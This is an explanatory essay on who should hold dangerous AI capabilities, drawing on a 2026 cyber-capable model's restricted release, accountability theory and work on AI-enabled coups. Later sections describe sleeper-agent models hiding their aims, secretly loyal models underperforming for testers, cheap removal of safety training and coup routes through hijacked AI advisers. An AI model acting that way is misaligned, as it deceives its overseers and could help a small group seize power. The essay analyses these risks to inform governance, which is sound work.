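# Who should control dangerous AI capabilities: accountable developers or unauthorised actors

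## The question and its basic terms

Artificial intelligence companies sell access to general-purpose models, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The handful of companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Some of their models have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that would let a user cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into well-defended networks or helping to make a biological weapon. People who argue over who should hold such capabilities are mostly weighing the risk that the companies might misuse or mishandle them against the risk that the capabilities might spread to people who answer to no one. How these risks compare depends a good deal on whether shareholder duties, liability, regulation or public scrutiny reliably constrain what a developer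 does with a dangerous model.

The threshold for "large-scale" is partly a matter of convention. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report released with the model in April 2026, gives the examples of more than 50 deaths in a single incident or a billion dollars of financial damage. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier developers, has nearly the same threshold, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* (2026). For weapons, Anthropic's thresholds depend on whom a model helps. One concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A higher one concerns expert-backed teams trying to make something far more destructive than COVID-19.

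A model also matters only for its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what its user could already do with other tools. That risk is small if the user could get the same instructions from a search engine or find the same software flaw with a free tool. Developers tend to talk about "uplift", which Anthropic explained, when it launched a later model, as help towards serious harm that a malicious user couldn't have got from other sources. Every public release raises the baseline for these comparisons by increasing what everyone can already do.

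### The Mythos release

This became a practical matter on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that it did not plan to put on general sale. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine.

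The developer chose those examples from its best results, but outside testing broadly supports them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute later reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. But the simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but doesn't establish what it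 could have done against a well-defended one.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, assesses how new these capabilities were, treating finding flaws separately from exploiting them. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at exploiting flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch could not tell whether it was also ahead at finding them. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money behind them. In curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, Mythos Preview found a single low-severity flaw. The risk it added in April probably came more from turning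 flaws into working attacks than from finding them.

Anthropic responded by releasing the model only to users it had chosen, through a service it could monitor and switch off. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code before attackers had a comparable model. The results strengthened the case for giving defenders a head start, because fixing flaws proved much slower than finding them. By 22 May, when Anthropic published the initial update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. In a separate scan of open-source projects, Anthropic had reported an estimated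 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the code, who had patched 75 of them.

Anthropic chose the recipients. The company states in a footnote to the system card that its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction. No law required it either, and Just Security pointed out that no regulator could have demanded it and no government could have stopped a wide release. Organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), while OpenAI vetted applicants for its own less-guarded models in much the same way. Critics such as the security writer Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), objected to a private company making such choices on its own.

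"Unilaterally" slightly overstates what happened next. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* (2026) reports that in late April the White House told Anthropic it opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos. In a statement carried in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic described "collaborative conversations" with the government about further recipients. On 2 June the company admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, after several weeks of work with its partners, the industry and the US government. So the government had some say over who got the model, but no published rule set out how much.

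Anthropic then quickly loosened the restriction. In its 2 June announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Anthropic credited months of work on the safeguards, which it now judged robust enough, but did not say what had changed in those seven days.

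Anthropic released one model as two products. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or about copying the model's abilities into a rival, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards in Claude Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing partners at first. External testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats all the safeguards) and found none, although the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was switching both models off for all customers because of an export-control order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that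 Fable 5 came back worldwide at the end of June.

### Who can hold a capability

By the autumn, people had Mythos-class abilities on different terms. "Having" a capability can mean anything from owning the model to receiving one of its answers, so it helps to consider the possible holders in order of how close they are to the developer.

- The developer's own staff come first. Internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model inside the company, needs no release. Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour internal review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. During training there is also a "helpful only" version with no safeguards.
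- Chosen partners get a restricted release. Since October 2026 Anthropic has graded this access in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier with a government identity document. The middle tier is for professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, and allows up to 75 users per organisation. The top tier allows 25, covers testing of things like power grids and interbank transfer systems, and involves the US government in reviewing each applicant.
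- Paying customers get the model behind filters. They may also get less than that: in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company describes products that run Mythos in the background and hand over only a result, such as a patch. The customer has no way to ask for an attack.
- Anyone at all can hold an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and whoever has a copy can run the model without its developer. Once a company lets the public download them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025, it cannot undo the release.
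- Intruders, or unauthorised actors, use a capability without the developer's permission or against its rules. They may have stolen a password or the weights themselves, or they may be ordinary customers who have found a way around the safeguards. Within weeks of the April launch, Just Security noted, reports emerged that a group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

The usual framing, accountable developers or unauthorised actors, fits the first and last of these reasonably well but the middle ones badly, especially users of open-weight models. These users have permission, so they are not unauthorised, but the developer keeps no record of what they do on their own machines and cannot cut them off. They can still be prosecuted under ordinary criminal law if someone can trace the crime to them. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models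 within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If one of those companies published its weights, people would gain a large and dangerous capability without breaking any rule.

Intruders also complicate the division between accountable developers and unauthorised actors, because they often steal capabilities from an accountable holder. Leaving a capability with developers keeps it from thieves only if the developers, and everyone they give access to, can keep thieves out. Each new partner helps the defence but is also another place to steal from, which is presumably why Anthropic made the 150 organisations meet its security requirements before giving them access. Government agencies complicate the division further, because they are authorised users with their own reasons to attack other people's networks. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access in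 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, was using Mythos by the spring, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026).

Authorisation is a poor guide to the danger. A more useful question about any holder, including the developer, is who would find out if it misused the capability and what they could do about it.

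### What accountability means

In everyday speech, an "accountable" company is one that behaves responsibly. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can hold the actor to account. The difference matters for the Mythos decision because one can think that Anthropic acted well in April and still doubt that it would have faced any consequences had it acted badly.

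For the mechanism, the standard definition comes from Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Accountability there is a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Three requirements follow:

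- someone to answer to, who can ask questions and judge the replies
- information about the conduct, good enough to judge it by
- a consequence that bites.

The last of these is stricter than Bovens's wording, which requires only that consequences be possible and counts informal ones such as bad publicity. That is enough to decide whether an arrangement counts as accountability, but whether it constrains a company with a great deal of money at stake depends on how severe the consequences are.

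Transparency alone fails this test, in Bovens's view, because publishing information doesn't oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise it. A developer can publish a system card running to hundreds of pages and still answer to nobody. Control also differs from accountability. A cap of 25 users or a rule about passwords directs conduct in advance, and can work very well without anyone having to justify anything. Accountability comes afterwards, which seems too late when the harm is a pandemic or a crippled power grid. Bovens would reply that actors anticipate judgement and adjust beforehand, but this works only if they expect the judgement to come and to have consequences for them.

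Glasswing shows how uneven accountability can be within one programme. Partners answer to Anthropic, which by default keeps 30 days of their traffic for safety monitoring and may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees violations. This arrangement has all the parts of accountability, although Anthropic is judging customers who pay it. Anthropic's own choice of partners is much less accountable. The company published a good deal about the model, but according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), it declined to name the organisations it added in June, so outsiders could not check who had got in or why. In April, no regulator was responsible for questioning the selection or had the power to overrule it.

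Any mechanism for constraining a developer must meet all three conditions, because failing even one can leave misconduct unaddressed. The duty of oversight, or Caremark duty, requires the directors and officers of a Delaware company to make a good-faith effort to monitor its central risks. Shareholders can sue over a breach, but they must first learn of it. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. How well this duty constrains the directors depends partly on who may complain when they strike the balance badly. Liability lets victims sue, but it deters less when the harm exceeds what the wrongdoer could ever pay, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Regulators and the press depend on what they can find out about work done inside the company.

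The hardest case for all of them is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by using AI in place of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. If the group succeeded, it could shut down or take over the courts and agencies meant to judge it, so the threat of later judgement would deter it only to the extent that it expected to fail.

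## The case for control by accountable developers

People who would leave dangerous capabilities with frontier developers don't have to think the companies especially wise or good. They need only think that a company is a better holder than an open-ended number of strangers. The strongest version of their case has five premises:

1. A developer that hosts a model, running it on computers under its own control, can monitor use, limit it, cut off a user, repair the safeguards and withdraw the model. It has none of these powers over a copy of the weights in someone else's hands.
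2. While few people have access, the developer can let defenders use the model before attackers get anything comparable.
3. A company has an address, assets, licences and a reputation to lose, whereas a criminal group has nothing of the kind within reach.
4. If any one of many people could cause a catastrophe with a capability, sooner or later someone would, because some people cannot be deterred.
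5. Even if every holder meant well, the most optimistic of them would decide for everyone whether to take a dangerous step.

Dangerous capabilities should stay with a few companies that others can hold to account, as long as that is feasible.

### What a host can do

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add investigating abuse to the host's powers and point out that a developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to other software and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. A safety test of the released model therefore reveals little about the versions people later run.

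Hosted models have a similar weakness. Another team removed a closed model's protections through the service that lets customers train it on their own examples. But a host can detect such an attack and cut off the customer.

A host can also withdraw a model quickly when told to, as Anthropic did after the export-control order in June. DeepSeek could not have withdrawn the copies of its model that people had already downloaded, even if ordered to.

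These powers help only to the extent that the host can detect misuse, and theft of the weights ends them as surely as a public release does. They also don't settle who should write the rules. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to decide who may use the most capable models, because nobody checks a developer's classification of its own products. They would keep open weights for less capable models, since these let people work privately, adapt a model to a neglected language and audit it without the developer's permission.

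### A head start for defenders

The same skill finds a software flaw for the person who will fix it and for the person who will exploit it, so the order in which they get the skill matters, which was Anthropic's reason for starting Glasswing. The policy writer Dean Ball, in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, an essay of May 2026, explained why companies that maintain software are good recipients: they have a plain interest in finding and fixing their own flaws, whereas criminals are almost purely attackers. Governments are harder to place because they sometimes keep flaws secret for espionage. (Ball later joined OpenAI, as Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports, and so now has a stake in the matter.)

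Some defenders have used the head start well. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model.

Fixing flaws in open-source code has gone much worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a count by a security vendor, found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings in early November and marked 217 of them as fixed. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. Volunteers maintain much of this code, and some had asked Anthropic in the spring to report flaws more slowly.

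However, the ledger leaves out a large part of the programme. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's count against Anthropic's own figures and noted that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) put the total of verified flaws at 129,000 or more by October, so most of them must be missing from the ledger. But that total doesn't show how many flaws the partners have fixed.

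The head start appears to give a real advantage to companies that repair their own code, but only a slight one to projects that depend on volunteers. It is also temporary, because once other companies have comparable models, an attacker could independently find any flaw that remains unfixed.

### A company within reach

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest account of how outsiders can constrain an AI developer in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He argues for letting companies build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that could transform the economy and national security) under ordinary property law and government regulation. The company's home government can block a product, or halt development until the company meets a safety standard. Other governments can keep it out of their markets. Shareholders can vote, and members of the public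 can buy elsewhere, refuse to work there or damage the brand. Bostrom compares such a company to American arms manufacturers, which are private but answer closely to a government that is their main customer, vets their staff and posts its own employees in their plants.

Even informal government pressure can influence an accountable developer. Ball observed that when the White House opposed wider access to Mythos in April, it had followed no formal process and relied on no particular legal authority. Anthropic still delayed access for its next large group of partners until June, whereas a ransomware gang would have had no reason to wait.

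Pressure on one company achieves less if its competitors cannot be pressured too. Bostrom concedes that when one company holds back a harmful product, another may supply one instead.

### Why deterrence fails

For most crimes, it is enough for the police to catch a fair share of the culprits. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers a crime for which that isn't enough. He imagines that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that anyone could set one off with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Secrecy would not contain "easy nukes", because other scientists would soon rediscover the method, and no government could confiscate all the glass and batteries.

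Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution reliably solves global problems, and people have a wide variety of motives. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

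Threats of punishment would not deter everyone, even if every culprit were certain to be caught. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence. He guesses that halving this group would lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the number of attackers needed for devastation could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, and a halving covers less than a third of one order.

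Halving the number of people who can use a dangerous capability would also do little, but a developer that confines it to a couple of hundred vetted organisations cuts the number by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom similarly recommends that a few closely monitored providers sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody could simply buy a machine. Where a new technology is still hard to use, screening the few people who can use it could also give other defences time to develop. Bostrom would like protective technologies to arrive before the destructive ones, or as soon after them as possible, which is the reasoning behind the head start.

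How much of this carries over to AI depends on the capability. Bostrom counts an event as devastation only if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or more than halves global GDP for over a decade. Anthropic's and California's thresholds, about 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, are far lower. Help with a pandemic weapon could plausibly meet Bostrom's standard, but most hacking would not. Most criminal hackers want money, so punishment would deter them, but the worry is that the police can't reach them. With pandemic weapons, the worry is that some people would not be deterred even if the police could reach them.

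The economist Robin Hanson doubted that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he complained that nobody had produced a data series showing this trend, and he warned against basing policy on extreme cases. The UK institute's tests of Mythos Preview provide some of the evidence he wanted, since they show a steep rise in what one person with a model could attempt, but they measure ability rather than the harm Hanson asked about. Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

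The general remedy that Bostrom considers is policing intensive enough to stop nearly every attempt, together with strong global governance. This isn't control by companies either, and he deliberately says almost nothing about the dangers of such policing or governance. He does describe a danger from having only a few holders. Few people would release a plague, but many ordinary leaders might strike first if they feared that a rival was about to. Bostrom suggests that the heads of the Manhattan Project might have accepted a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere to keep Nazi Germany from a nuclear monopoly. Developers who fear falling behind one another have a milder version of the same incentive, even when there are few of them.

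### The most optimistic holder

People who hold a dangerous capability can do harm without intending to. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, the person with the most favourable view of that step effectively decides whether it is taken.

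Their model assumes N agents who all want what is best for everyone and are considering a step with true value V. Each agent estimates V with some random error and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one agent takes a harmful step is 1 − F(−V)^N. When V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent takes the step about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%, although none of them is selfish or biased.

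Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is such a step, because one company can take it for everyone and nobody can undo it. But this makes the curse an awkward premise for defenders of the developers, because if several companies have comparable models, the one most confident that release is safe decides for all of them. The curse supports having fewer holders, or a rule that binds them all, but not leaving each company to its own judgement.

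Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies for the unilateralist's curse. The agents can pool what they know, require a larger expected benefit before acting, vote, or let one member decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action, but everyone would then depend on that person's judgement. Sole control by one company has the same weakness. The model also assumes that whoever decides is disinterested, and a company that earns money from a release isn't. Deferring to national law may only shift the curse from companies to countries, since the most permissive country would then decide.

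*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, by contrast, defends people who act alone, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that history gives this view some support. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, when most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that a fair vote might include outsiders. The objection is weak against keeping model weights private, because released weights cannot be recalled if the person who released them was wrong. It is stronger inside the companies, where a norm of deferring to colleagues would also discourage employees from revealing misconduct.

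### Accountable in principle

A government laboratory or a university could also host a model, choose the first users and keep the number of holders small. Only the premise about reach favours companies for being accountable, and it establishes merely that somebody could hold them to account. A court can serve papers on a company with a known address, but accountability also requires information and a penalty. Ball, who wants these capabilities to spread widely among defenders, accepts that markets and liability often contain catastrophic risks poorly.

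Outsiders can question Anthropic about Project Glasswing, but the company does not have to answer and largely decides what information they get. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the programme's figures hard to understand and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect asked people to trust it. VulnCheck could later criticise the rate of repair because Anthropic publishes a ledger.

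Defenders can reply that weak accountability is better than none. When critics point out that rich people would own most of the shares in an AGI company, Bostrom asks "compared to what?", and the same question applies here. A developer with even a one-in-ten chance of a serious penalty has more reason to be careful than a gang with almost no chance of one. This is a good reply, but it relies on the assumptions that the developer and the gang are alike in every other respect and that giving one the capability keeps it from the other.

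The case for control by accountable developers would fail if intruders regularly obtained the capabilities developers were holding, or if a rival published the weights of an equally capable model within months. Restriction would then only briefly delay unauthorised access, and the world would face risks from both developers and unauthorised actors. The delay would be worth little if defenders left most security flaws unfixed. The case would also fail if developers seriously broke their own safety rules and nobody found out or penalised them, because they would then not be accountable at all.

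The case for control by accountable developers could fail even if they were more careful than unauthorised actors. A criminal group with a copy of a model can rob a bank or shut down a hospital, but a company with sole control of a far more capable model might be able to help a small group seize a state. If that harm were sufficiently greater, a lower chance of misuse would not make up for it.

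## The case against concentrating control in a few companies

Anyone who wants to seize and run a state needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that sufficiently capable AI would remove this check by doing these people's work. They think the people most likely to plot a coup are leaders of frontier developers, heads of state and military officials, which would mean that the danger comes from some of the holders who look most accountable.

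This argument concerns AI systems that would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. The models of April 2025 were far from this. If AI by 2030 used computing power as efficiently as a human brain, a developer could probably run millions or billions of copies, each working around the clock. Making AI do exactly what its owner wants wouldn't remove the danger, because someone plotting to seize power needs AI that obeys them.

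### How AI could replace the people who refuse

Even if nobody plans a coup, an institution could end up staffed with AI that obeys its leaders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robots to replace its soldiers amid tensions with a rival. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, who is commander-in-chief, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In another, a developer trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, because stricter ethical limits would slow the work down. Better rules are hard to write because leaders do have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal.

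A developer could also train a model to serve one person secretly while it appears to serve everyone. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", demonstration models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 such deception was crude and easy to discover, and building it into a major model would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Once AI does the research, there may be no human colleagues to notice if a chief executive tells the AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could do the same to its successor, and an army might eventually buy a later model with the same loyalty. Detection methods will improve too, so the plot might fail, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company and too little access to its training data.

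The remaining route, exclusive access, doesn't require an army or a ministry to have adopted AI. Would-be usurpers could keep one another in check if everyone had equally good systems, but Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising training costs push developers out, the first company to automate its own research could pull far ahead of the others, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. Access could also narrow inside a company, where executives could demand an unmonitored model on the grounds that monitoring slows them down, while automation leaves fewer employees who need access. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, interviewed in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), say safeguards on internal use are already patchy.

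These routes reinforce one another. Someone with sole access to the best AI researchers could insert loyalties into a model that nobody else had the skill to find. A secretly loyal model could work at full capability for one person and underperform for everyone else, including its testers.

### Whether a model is enough

One objection is that a model isn't enough for a coup, which also needs armed force, control of particular buildings, and a population that goes along with it. Mythos Preview could take over a small, undefended corporate network, but taking over a government is much harder.

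Forethought accepts much of this for the present. It says that existing military systems are neither autonomous enough nor common enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them. Three of its four routes to a military coup depend on armies deploying autonomous weapons widely. In these, a leader orders loyal machines to act, a developer uses the machines' hidden loyalties, or a hacker takes the machines over. In the fourth, a company or an official secretly builds a private force, such as a swarm of small armed drones, in automated factories. This works only if the factories run almost without people and nobody outside investigates where the electricity and materials are going.

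Forethought replies that a plotter doesn't have to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. It adds that some ways of seizing power need no robots. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, often by creating the impression that resistance was already pointless. Someone with much better hacking tools than anyone else could create that impression by breaking into military communications. If officers had come to rely on a single AI adviser, whoever controlled it could have every copy tell them simultaneously that the coup had broad support. An elected leader could move more slowly, using AI to find loopholes in the constitution and to prosecute opponents selectively.

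These conventional routes seem the most plausible in the near term, but they also leave the most human soldiers who could refuse orders. AI would reduce the number of accomplices a plotter needs, but not to zero. Forethought's evidence is mainly scenarios and historical comparisons, which can show that a route exists but not how likely anyone is to take it. The case for acting early still doesn't require a precise probability, because if AI speeds up its own development, it could become skilled at weapons design, hacking and strategy at about the same time, leaving little time to write rules afterwards.

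The argument applies to governments as much as to companies. Forethought thinks the risk is much higher with a single leading project than with several, and higher still if one person controls that project's best systems. Three rival companies with similar models could monitor one another's systems. Merging the companies under a government would remove that check, although it might make the weights harder to steal.

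### Sharing without publishing

Forethought first proposes rules about what AI may do. Developers would train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass the developer's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. Contracts would bar governments from using AI for partisan ends. Militaries would buy from several developers and divide command, so that no individual could direct enough machines to stage a coup.

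Other measures would make those rules hard to evade. A developer could log its own staff's use of its models, split the work of building them between separate teams, and have several people review all the code. It could record a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and store copies in several places, so that later tampering could be detected. Independent auditors with full access to the model and its training data would look for hidden loyalties, and the models could alert outsiders if someone asked for help with a coup. These measures would have to work against the company's most senior executives, which would be difficult for security staff who report to them.

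A powerful leader might remove these protections. Forethought admits this risk is real, but points out that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that other powerful people would object to losing information or a vote. It also expects many plotters to be opportunists who would try only if they had an easy chance. That seems reasonable for somebody who drifts into great power, but is less reassuring about somebody who has been planning for years.

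Of the remedies, sharing dangerous capabilities bears most directly on who should hold them. Making everything public would do the most to prevent exclusive access, but it would also give terrorists and hostile states help with weapons. Forethought therefore favours sharing with several parties who can check one another, and it would choose different parties for different capabilities.

| Capability | Who should have it | Main reason or condition |
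|---|---|---|
| Weapons development | A restricted group, with several government bodies overseeing it | Wide access would itself be dangerous |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, then a wider group | Several parties should watch for users who exploit flaws instead of fixing them |
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors | Nobody should be able to create a loyalty that others cannot detect |
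| Strategy | The public where possible; otherwise staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | No one should gain an overwhelming advantage |

A year later, Project Glasswing followed roughly this order for hacking capabilities by giving the model to defenders first. It did less to address the condition in the last column, since Anthropic was mainly responsible for monitoring the partners.

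### Who gets protected first

A company can also have too much power without anyone having plotted to get it. When Anthropic chose about 50 organisations to receive Mythos Preview, it also decided whose systems would be repaired first, using its own criteria and giving those left out no way to appeal. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie accepted that the company was trying to act responsibly and that starting with the largest software vendors was sensible. But they objected that if Anthropic overlooks a flaw in the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, the harm will fall on people "who never had a say".

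Schneier and Lie also had a technical reason to want a longer list of companies. Models like Mythos do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and the Linux kernel, and are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and the software of regional banks. Anthropic's own engineers don't know these areas well either. An attacker who knew one of these fields could make up for the model's weakness. Defenders would need equally specialised help, and Schneier and Lie doubted that 50 companies could supply it.

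Outsiders couldn't easily tell how good Mythos was. Anthropic reported that its contractors had checked 198 of the model's severity ratings and agreed with 89% of them, but it didn't say how often the unfiltered output flagged a flaw that wasn't there. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them, so without that figure an organisation denied access couldn't judge how much it was missing. Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits coordinated across countries, compulsory disclosure of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. They said this didn't require making Mythos widely available.

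In Anthropic's defence, somebody had to go first, and a long consultation would have used up the head start. Even some people wary of regulation support staggered release. Dean Ball reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, now thinks developers can't release models like Mythos to the public as soon as they are ready. Other tools were available too. Schneier noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published findings with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. This suggests that organisations left off the list could have got help elsewhere, although it doesn't show that those models would have found the flaws unprompted, because a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced it.

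None of this is a reason to deny an appeal to those who lost out. Anthropic could have acted just as quickly while publishing its criteria and letting an outsider hear complaints. Just Security described the public as "relieved—rather than protected".

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects to making restricted access a standing policy. The foreign and security policy think tank concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos as the first model of its kind. But it argues that open models would catch up within a year or so, and that the time and money spent on keeping people out should go into patching systems and making them harder to attack. It also points to the June export-control order, which showed other countries that Washington could cut off their access at will and may lead some to turn to Chinese models.

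The weakest part of this case is the claim that restricting access draws effort away from fixing flaws. Stimson notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency for 2027, but gives no reason to think the money went into controlling access. Glasswing combined restricting access with fixing flaws. Stimson's point about priorities is stronger, because few of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger have been fixed.

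Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes a broader version of the complaint, blaming fear of superintelligence for making AI less transparent and more consolidated. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes that fear more seriously but reaches a similar conclusion about the companies. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* warns of a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can work on the best models only if a handful of companies let them. His example is Fable 5, which launched with a safeguard against copying the model's abilities that switched users to a weaker model without telling them. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later. Konwinski objected that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make", so a better decision by Anthropic would not have resolved his objection.

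Konwinski proposes a limited form of openness through a research commons, in which universities, companies and public funders would pool money, computing power and access to state-of-the-art models. Scientists could then work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. His main reason is that safety depends on finding errors, and a closed company has fewer people looking for them. He accepts that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. It would also be another gatekeeper, because it would have to decide whom to admit and how to protect the weights from theft. But researchers refused by one gatekeeper could apply to another with different interests.

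### Letting anyone have the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, no company controls who can use the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of the benefits of publishing weights. It is a joint work of Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

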